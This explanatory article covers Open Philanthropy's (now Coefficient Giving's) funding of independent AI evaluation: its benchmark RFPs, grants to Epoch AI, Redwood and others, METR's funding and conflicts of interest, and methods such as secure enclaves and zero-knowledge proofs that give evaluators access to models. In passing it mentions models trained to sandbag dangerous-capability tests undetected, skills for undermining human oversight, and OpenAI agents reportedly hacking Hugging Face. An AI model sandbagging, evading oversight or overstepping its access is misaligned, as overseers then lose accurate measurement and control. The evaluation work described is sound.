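# Open Philanthropy's funding of independent AI evaluation: its requests for proposals, evaluator organisations, model access and government institutes

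## The funder and its two requests for proposals on AI evaluation

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser based in San Francisco. It supports causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, and it also pays researchers outside the AI companies to measure what AI systems can do. It has awarded some of this funding through requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public calls that describe the work a funder wants and invite anyone to apply. Open Philanthropy opened an RFP on AI benchmarks in November 2023 and a broader one on AI evaluation in early 2025. It has also supported whole organisations in the field, including Epoch AI.

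The funder's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). In its grant notices, Open Philanthropy therefore "recommended" a sum, and Good Ventures lists the award as its own. When Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The new name was meant to reflect its wider role advising other donors, who supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025. Its new website shows each fund's featured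 grants instead of one central database, which makes it harder for outsiders to add up its spending on a subject as narrow as AI evaluation.

### Why outsiders measure AI

A capability evaluation is the whole process of measuring what a model can do, including the tasks, test conditions and reporting. A benchmark is one part of that process, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers reuse to compare models.

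In 2023, Open Philanthropy began its case for funding better benchmarks with a disagreement among experts. Some expected systems built on large language models to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement, and cited a 2022 forecasting tournament. Sceptical and worried experts in the tournament had made the same forecasts for scores on MATH and MMLU, two popular question-and-answer tests, so the actual scores could not be used to determine which group was right.

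By 2025 the argument had more to do with policy. Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and "if-then commitments" had become a favoured form of self-regulation, in which a developer promises to take a stated precaution, such as pausing training or tightening security, if a model reaches a stated capability. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can all accept such a rule, since it requires no action until the capability appears. But the rule depends on accurate measurement, and a developer that measures its own model stands to lose from a high score. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations says that developers "have incentives to downplay model risks". Governments that tie legal duties to capabilities face the same problem.

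After Open Philanthropy announced the 2025 call on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter dismissed the companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing" and argued that no decision could follow from scores on the benchmarks then in use. Open Philanthropy replied that the companies were not the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks should not govern the release of models in the long run anyway. It described the scores as imperfect proxies that provide some evidence about catastrophic risk, and said the benchmarks would have to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them. I think that assessment went about as far as the evidence allowed.

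### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

Ajeya Cotra announced two calls for proposals on 10 November 2023 in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. At the time, Cotra oversaw Open Philanthropy's giving to research that could clarify the risks from AI. The larger call was for benchmarks of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent of this kind consists of a language model and a program that carries out the actions the model selects, feeds the results back to it and keeps a record of what has happened so far.

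Each project had to deliver a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including computing costs. It accepted applications from academics, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies. It ruled out tests of chatbots that only answer questions, tests of a model's values, and tests of whether an agent refuses harmful requests. The aim was to learn how well an agent works when it does not refuse.

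The staff judged proposals by three criteria, which they nicknamed the "three Cs". One was construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a measurement tracks what it claims to measure. The staff wanted to measure the effect of agents on the real world in the near future, so they preferred tasks from actual professions. They held video games and board games to a higher bar, since a sceptic and an enthusiast will draw quite different conclusions from the same chess score.

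The hardest tasks also had to be consequential: a wide range of researchers would agree that an agent able to do them would have a massive economic impact or pose massive risks. The text cites AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell the system to make a million dollars. In practice, it was enough to include one or more tasks that would take a typical expert in a well-paid profession a few hours.

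The last of the Cs was a continuous scale. Scores on several earlier benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, and a measure that jumps like that gives no warning. The staff said they did not know how to prevent such jumps. They suggested partial credit, tasks graded from a small change in a small program to the overhaul of a large one, and a count of how often a human had to help.

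In exchange, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up low cost, objective scoring, exact reproducibility, and large numbers of tasks. It would accept ten or twenty tasks, whereas WebArena, an existing benchmark of errands on websites, had 812. On a ten-task benchmark, one lucky success raises the score by ten percentage points, and human graders add further noise.

### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy closed the call on 26 July 2024 after awarding $25 million. The grants included $2,077,350 to New York University for a benchmark of agents' cyber operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* lists a July 2024 award of $1.7 million over two years to the Center for Open Science to test whether models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. Open Philanthropy's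 *Cambridge in America Data Science Benchmark* describes a grant of $517,693 for a project on data science.

Two grants concerned the automation of AI research. Open Philanthropy's *Algorithmic Research Group Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking 2024* reports a grant of $1,052,500, and its *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* reports one of $863,143 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan. Cotra has described Narayanan as well known for his scepticism about stories of explosive AI progress. He was a sensible choice for a programme that hoped to produce evidence both camps would accept.

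Cybench is the clearest example of what a grant could achieve. It consists of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercises take many steps, and the hardest take humans days, according to Open Philanthropy. By early 2025 the British and American government AI institutes had used Cybench to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But it measures only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability. It does not directly test whether a model can discover the rare, previously unknown software flaws that the most capable attackers exploit, so a high score leaves open how close a model is to being able to carry out a catastrophic attack.

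The companion call covered every other kind of evidence about the effects of language models, including randomised trials of whether workers get faster with AI, polls of users, interviews with companies and expert forecasts. It closed on 3 May 2024 after $2 million in grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, though Cotra later put the figure at $2–3 million. One result was a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks one or two hundred AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters to predict benchmark scores and real-world events, such as whether companies will report that they are hiring more slowly because of AI. This call drew far fewer applications than the one for benchmarks, so benchmarks received roughly ten times as much money. Cotra attributes the shortage of applications to the difficulty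 of thinking of good measures other than benchmarks, even though everyone agrees that benchmarks overstate how well AI performs in practice.

### The objection that benchmarks speed up AI

An agent benchmark is also useful to people who build agents. It shows them where their system fails and gives them a score to improve, and a good score may attract investors. In mid-2024 critics raised this point about two of the grants, worried that money for measuring agents had gone to people who also advance them. One grant, for $1,045,620, paid for a software-engineering benchmark under Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton, as recorded in Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. With the other, Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for Graham Neubig's benchmark of the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Both professors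 develop agents as well as tests, and Neubig co-founded a company that builds an open-source agent for writing software.

Before it opened the call, Open Philanthropy had considered whether the work might speed up AI development. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023), Cotra acknowledged that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, which she thought harmful. But she believed two benefits outweighed this harm. Good measurements would convince people that little time was left, if that was true, and would make it possible to tie precautions to capabilities.

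Cotra then checked whether informed colleagues agreed, because she feared the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency of a risky project to go ahead because the person most optimistic about it can start it alone. She wrote to 47 senior people who worked full-time on existential risk from AI, and 30 answered. Eleven were positive about the requests for proposals, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 also said their first instinct was to feel torn.

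Nate Soares, who had no overall view, feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once a test revealed a dangerous capability. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his support depended on the size of the training runs. He wrote that a $5 million run to make a model better at acting in game environments would be bad, but that fine-tuning runs under about $1 million were probably fine.

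This has limits as a poll, because Cotra chose the recipients and told them her own view in the invitation, and her husband, Paul Christiano, was one of the respondents. His organisation housed the evaluation team that later became METR, and the marriage made that team ineligible to apply. The poll does show that Cotra was not acting against the judgement of most of the people she consulted.

The call excluded projects whose main purpose was to design better agents, although Open Philanthropy accepted that some grantees would improve agents incidentally while establishing a baseline. The slides for a webinar that month, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, add that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing a benchmark.

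I think this is a fair answer about where the money went. Both of the disputed grants were for benchmarks, and a funder can check whether a benchmark exists and works far more easily than it can check on open-ended research. But thirty people's expectations in September 2023 don't show the indirect effect, which is how much agent development the finished benchmarks went on to guide.

### Cotra's account of running the programme

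Cotra has since described the work to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, in an interview recorded in 2025 and published after the change of name. She had done research at Open Philanthropy for about six years and had never made a grant when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its foundation's grantees lost their promised funding, and she made some 50 emergency grants in about six weeks. It bothered her how often decisions in technical AI safety depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about the problem. She wanted an argument for each line of research that could withstand hostile questions.

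In late 2023 she took over the technical safety portfolio, which had no leader. She handled renewals quickly, using the usual rules of thumb, and put more effort into the request for proposals on benchmarks. It was Open Philanthropy's narrowest and most closely argued technical request so far. Much of the application form was meant to push applicants towards harder and more realistic tasks than they had in mind.

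She is "pretty happy" with the result, but acknowledges that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less effort on each. The management went less well. Holden Karnofsky, her manager and the person she usually debated ideas with, left the organisation, and the remaining leaders let her proceed without much debate about her approach. Several colleagues worked part-time on the call for proposals, and she suspects she might have completed the grants faster alone. In September 2024 she began a four-month sabbatical.

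Her view of benchmarks is now less favourable than the one in the 2023 text. She points out that they saturate, meaning that scores climb to the ceiling, someone builds a harder set, and the cycle starts again. Even perfect scores on the 2025 benchmarks would not have convinced her that a model could take over the world. She does not expect benchmark scores alone to make anyone raise an alarm, and would look instead for signs such as AI companies making discoveries faster than before.

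### The 2025 call

Saturation was also a major reason for a new call for proposals, which Open Philanthropy opened in early 2025 with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Expressions of interest were due by 1 April. Its staff noted that a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat humans in two of the five categories they cited from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. They also noted that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, had risen from 56% to 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for human experts. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, models had gone from under 2% to the 25% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model.

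The new call had three areas, the first of which was benchmarks for agents. In 2023 a benchmark could qualify by showing whether agents might replace office workers. Open Philanthropy now wanted tasks tied to a specific route to global catastrophe, and was particularly interested in automated AI research, cyberattacks, adaptation to unfamiliar hostile environments, and skills for undermining human oversight. The tasks also had to be harder. Ones that took a typical expert a few hours had been enough in 2023, but the new ones would probably have to take world-class experts days. Continuous scoring, one of the three Cs in 2023, was now listed as nice to have.

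Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests, on which success would itself be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. The existing tests could rule out a risk but not confirm one. If a model fails an easy test of laboratory knowledge, for example, evaluators can be fairly confident that it is not dangerous in that respect. They learn much less if it passes, because the test covers only a first step towards doing harm.

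The second area was the science of evaluation. A score describes a model at the time of the test, with the prompts and tools the testers gave it. Better tools or further training may raise the score later, and nobody could predict by how much. The staff asked for research on such gains, on whether cheap tests can stand in for expensive ones, and on how results mislead. Because developers have a conflict of interest, the staff also asked how easily someone could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities without the testers noticing. The third area was access for outside evaluators and the infrastructure they need, including ways to verify a test result without handing over the model. The staff still worried about acceleration, and under this heading they asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets for developers.

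Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which was meant to take no more than an hour. Those who passed could expect to spend two to six hours on a full proposal. If the proposal succeeded, a grant investigator would work through the plan and budget with the applicant. Most applicants rejected at the first stage would get no feedback.

It is much less clear what the 2025 call paid for than what the 2023 call did. Coefficient Giving's page for the 2025 call gives neither a total nor a list of grants, while the page for the earlier call opens with the $25 million. We therefore know from the higher ceiling per grant what the funder was prepared to spend, but not what it spent. The call had closed by 14 April 2025, and Open Philanthropy pointed later applicants to its general call on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on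 AI governance, the staff explained that they would spend more of their time finding and filling critical gaps themselves, and that they would probably open more governance calls but had not decided when.

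## Grants to evaluator organisations, and the question of independence

Through its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy paid for finished benchmarks built to its own specification. General support instead funds an organisation as a whole, including its staff's pay between projects. The staff choose which questions to study, so they can drop work that is no longer useful and start work that no funder has thought to request.

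General support also creates a different kind of dependence. A professor whose benchmark grant runs out still has a university job, but an organisation that relies on general support may have to lay people off if its main donor doesn't renew. Its staff know this, and it can affect their work even if the donor never comments on a finding.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in machine learning, such as the cost of developing AI, the energy it will need and the bottlenecks that could stop companies from building larger models. It also built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Open Philanthropy's support began before Epoch existed. It gave $42,000 to the organisation AI Safety Support to expand a research group led by Jaime Sevilla, who later founded Epoch, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning*. Epoch AI's *Funders*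 lists the grants that followed.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
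| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These grants total about $47.8 million, nearly half of it from the October 2026 grant. Grants up to March 2025 total about $13.3 million. At least one date is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the $4.13 million award to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does.

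The smallest grant in the table was the one most like an RFP grant. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records that Epoch planned to use the $70,000 to hold a tournament for human mathematicians on some of the FrontierMath problems, so that people could compare models' scores with human ones. The general support left Epoch much freer. Epoch AI attributes its early work on data scarcity and on inference-time scaling (letting a model compute for longer to get better answers) to its own views about which questions matter.

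The other donations for which Epoch gives an amount total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96% of the itemised money. Its share of Epoch's total income is lower, because Epoch leaves out gifts under $70,000, gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and also earns money from contracts whose value it doesn't publish. Epoch aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge and puts any profit back into its work, mainly its public research. Its clients have included investment firms, the British government, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. These contracts make Epoch less dependent on one foundation, but some of the money comes from companies whose models it measures.

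That became a problem with FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid Epoch to develop the benchmark and had access to much of the problem set. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3's record score on the benchmark. TechCrunch reported the resulting criticism in January 2025.

Epoch AI now says it is "committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". Data access matters because a developer that has seen the questions can train on them, whoever paid for the test. Epoch lists OpenAI's original contract alongside two from 2026, one for an audit of FrontierMath's data and one for a program to check answers to a set of open problems, but it may omit contracts worth less than $30,000. Before accepting a contract, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes.

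The late disclosure concerned a developer's contract, not the foundation's much larger grants, which were public. General support may even offer some protection, since an organisation with $22.7 million in new funding can afford to turn down a contract with bad terms, although it can't easily do without the donor.

### Who pays for METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is the best-known independent evaluator. The grant records support a much weaker claim than the common assumption that Open Philanthropy funds METR.

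METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. Open Philanthropy gave ARC two general support grants in 2022, of $265,000 and $1,250,000. The larger grant ran for two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, and its stated purpose was research on how to align AI with human interests, with no mention of evaluations. General support can go anywhere in an organisation, so some of the $1.5 million may well have reached the evaluation team, but nobody outside ARC can say how much.

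METR's first large funding as a separate organisation came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED, the conference organisation. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities in AI systems. About $17 million of that was for METR. The announcement's partial list of the Audacious Project's donors includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, but not Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

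Canary may be one source of the confusion. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on the project, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. So the foundation funds part of a collaboration that includes METR, but it gave the money to RAND. It is unclear whether the grant counts towards the $38 million.

METR currently thanks the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations including Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences. It also names pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, a government institute and several individual donors. Coefficient Giving is not on the list. Its absence isn't quite proof that it doesn't fund METR directly, because the list ends with "many others", and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects its confidentiality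 rules cover. But there is no known record of a direct grant, and it would be odd for METR to thank individuals by name and leave out the largest funder in its field.

METR has not published a reason for the absence. Its *Why donate?* says only that METR stays independent by relying on "a wide range of independent donors". *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, claims that METR "deliberately diversified away" from the foundation's money, but cites no statement from METR to support this. The article is also careless with figures, giving $336 million both as the foundation's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. The only documented obstacle, Cotra's marriage to Christiano, ruled the team out of the 2023 call but doesn't explain the absence since then.

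### Cash, credits and lab employees

METR takes no money from AI companies. Writing as METR's head in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes previously said it was open to donations from individual lab staff, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

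The stricter rule makes it harder for METR to raise money. Barnes explained that METR needs people who might otherwise work at a frontier lab, and that rising pay at the labs makes them expensive to hire. Many of the people who both understand METR's work and could afford to support it are lab employees.

The ban covers employees but not investors. METR received $548,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source. Tallinn also led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The grant is small compared with METR's $17 million from the Audacious Project, but a donor with money in Anthropic has at least as much at stake in a METR report as a junior engineer at Anthropic does.

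METR also accepts free use of the companies' models in the form of tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill usage. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free use for a particular evaluation raises few questions, since it would be hard to test a model without access to it. Free use for METR's other research is closer to a gift. If a company withdrew it after a critical report, METR would have to find money for that research elsewhere or do less of it.

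### Personal ties and the rules for them

The foundation's links to METR are mostly through people. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its Director of AI Strategy while also an unpaid adviser to METR, according to an earlier version of his METR profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. He is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR disclosed all of this on the profile, which now lists him as a former adviser. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025.

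Cotra moved from Open Philanthropy to METR, where she now assesses loss-of-control risks. She contributed to the strategy for the foundation's AI giving in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Her husband, Paul Christiano, was a technical adviser to METR and sat on its board, but he is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in a footnote to its 2023 call for proposals.

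The same document points to an influence unrelated to grants, which a list of funders would not show. Cotra and her colleagues thanked Barnes and Christiano for comments on a draft, cited METR's tasks as an example of what they wanted, and referred applicants to METR's software and its standard format for tasks. METR was ineligible for the money, but it helped to shape what others would receive it for. This is ordinary in a small field, where the people best able to criticise a call for proposals are often the ones who do the work.

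METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing any that remain in its reports on companies. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team reviews it and recommends a remedy, which may be to tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the investigator from the grant investigation. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and forbids them from trading shares on a restricted list.

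*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced the foundation's grants, but claimed that no mechanism exists to prevent this. That is overstated, because the conflict-of-interest policy is one, though imperfect. The policy binds current staff, but it covers a founder who has left, or a former colleague who now works for an evaluator, only if a grant investigator lists that person as, say, a close friend or a mentor. Coefficient Giving publishes a summary of the policy but doesn't say how often anyone has stepped aside, so outsiders can't check whether it is enforced.

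### Redwood Research, Palisade Research and a narrow base

Redwood Research's income varied much more than Epoch's. Redwood works mainly on AI control, methods meant to keep a system safe even if the model is trying to deceive its overseers. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.3 million in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026). *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings in which Redwood reported revenue of $10 million that year and $22,060 the next, against expenses of $2.9 million. Redwood used its reserves to keep operating. A nonprofit may record several years of support in the year a donor promises it, so the fall need not mean that a donor lost faith, but it does mean that Redwood had almost no other income.

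In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36,566,000, according to grant records cited in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The following summer, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes the resulting report as the joint work of two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. Coefficient Giving was thus a major funder of Redwood but, as far as the records show, not of METR. However, the two organisations are not fully separate, since METR also lists Greenblatt among its technical staff.

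Palisade Research, a smaller case, studies how AI could be misused for hacking, deception and persuasion. Open Philanthropy gave it two general support grants totalling $2,123,463 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces who carried out and paid for 519 evaluations reported in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small number of outside evaluators worked repeatedly across different companies, and some had funding from the developers they were helping to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources paid for the outside work, and the funding was more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The study could count only what the parties disclosed, so it may have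 missed both evaluators and funders.

### Money from AI shares

Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given away by September 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The next large donors may come from AI companies. In January, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders, who include Karnofsky's wife, had pledged to give away that share. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion if the company went public at a valuation of $380 billion. That is more than five times what Coefficient Giving had given away by September.

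The pledge has no named recipients. But Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to become the two main channels for the new money. TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It argued that if AI shares fell, funding for checks on AI would shrink just as the need for them grew.

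The second half of that argument is doubtful. Shares might fall because progress had stalled, and then there would be less to check. Epoch AI reasons the opposite way, holding semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio on the grounds that any gains will come in the scenarios where its work matters most. It would be worse for evaluators if models kept improving while competition drove down the companies' profits.

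The incentive to go easy on a company is more troubling than the risk of a crash. An evaluator would know that a harsh report on Anthropic could lower the value of shares that donors intend to give away, and this could make it more lenient even if no donor asked.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has not answered this point directly, because Smith did not ask him about it. When asked about the impression that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation", he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said it lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it tried to be collegial and share notes. He had "basically no idea" how large the organisation might become, since the Anthropic donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves. He also defended philanthropy's role in scrutinising AI, arguing that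 governments move slowly and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves".

That is a good argument for having philanthropists pay for scrutiny, but it is weaker when their money is in shares of the companies under scrutiny. METR's ban covers gifts made at an employee's direction, so an Anthropic employee could not donate to METR through an intermediary. It is less clear how the ban applies to a pooled fund in which employees give the money and someone else chooses the grantees, and METR already accepts money from pooled funds.

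## Getting outside evaluators access to frontier models

Evaluators need access to models as well as funding. A few companies own the strongest models and decide who may use them, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. In its 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that outside evaluators already had too little time and access, which led to rushed and uncertain results, and it expected the problem to get worse. Companies have good reason to tighten security as their models become more capable, since nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). But tighter security tends to restrict evaluators' access too.

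Open Philanthropy wanted to know what access an evaluator needs for each kind of judgement, how much that access weakens security, and whether outsiders could check a result without that access.

### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a paper from January 2026, sorts access into three broad levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. The paper also covers useful steps within each level.

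Ordinary queries are enough to show that a model can do something, but they are poor evidence that it can't, because a refusal looks much like a failure and the safeguards on a public product may hide what the model can do. Limits on the number of queries can also leave an evaluator with too few results for a statistically significant finding. Query access poses little security risk, at least for a released model, since any customer has the same access.

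A "helpful-only" model answers without refusing, so if it fails at a dangerous task, refusal can't be the reason. Evaluators also benefit from reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, which may reveal that the model is underperforming or planning something harmful. But a stolen login to a helpful-only model would give the thief an assistant with no safeguards. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

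Output probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. An evaluator can use them to see when a model nearly gave the right answer, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show. They also give a competitor more information for training an imitation of the model.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out harmful abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. That limit matters if someone may later steal the weights and retrain the model. But the test can produce a more dangerous model, and the training examples may be too sensitive to share with the developer.

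Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between a question and its answer. Researchers can search them for knowledge or reasoning that does not appear in the text. An evaluator who holds the weights can do this and everything above without the developer seeing the test questions. Sharing the weights is also the riskiest arrangement, because a single leak exposes the whole model.

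Evaluators also need some information about a model's training, which they may lack even if they have its weights. They need it to judge whether the test questions were in the training data and to assess a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. But this information is a trade secret for the developer. Open Philanthropy asked for research on the minimum an evaluator must know, which suggests that evaluators had not yet agreed on what to request from companies.

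### Running a test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which the hardware encrypts the memory and shields the running program from the machine's owner. An evaluator can use one to test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer never sees the test. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions and mark the answers. Both inspect it for ways to leak data.
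2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement of exactly which code it is running, called an attestation. Both sides check the signature against the chip maker's keys.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the questions in the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, with a signed record that ties the score to that model, that test and that code.

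*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype of this kind, which its developers tested on standard benchmarks with Meta's Llama-3.1. The signed results go to a public registry, so users can later verify that the model they are using passed.

An enclave runs the model itself, which avoids the enormous extra calculation that a mathematical proof requires, but everyone has to trust the chip maker. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the guarantee depends on the vendor's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to indirect leaks, and that it does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia says the protection on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". That exclusion is a problem for an audit because the developer, the party with a reason to cheat, often controls the building where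 the chips are.

Companies are also interested in enclaves for their own security. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published what they described as an early sketch of a design in which a server releases decryption keys only to a machine that has started up with approved software.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than the hardware an enclave relies on, to show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that a particular model gave a particular answer, and the secret is the model's weights.

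The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, and the developer cannot later swap in different ones without detection. The developer then runs the evaluator's questions through the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produced the answers. The evaluator checks the proof, which takes far less work than computing it, and grades the answers. Open Philanthropy cited earlier work in its call that used zkSNARKs, a family of compact zero-knowledge proofs, to verify performance claims about models with private weights.

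In this procedure, unlike in an enclave, the developer sees the questions because it needs them to run the model. The evaluator must therefore write new questions for each round or accept that the developer may train on the old ones.

The main obstacle used to be the amount of computation needed to build a proof. The developer has to express every step of the model's calculation as equations and then do a great deal of further arithmetic on them. The call cited zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models of up to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which took just under fifteen minutes per answer at that size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at about six and a half minutes on a smaller model. Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models.

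| System | Model | Measured cost | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds per answer | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 71–93 times the time needed to read the same text normally | about 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |

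A team at Anthropic and several universities and companies developed FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to check that the advertised model produced a response. It also mentions verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it needs less computation than its total size suggests. The cost in the table is Song's reading of the technical report. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives nearly the same range.

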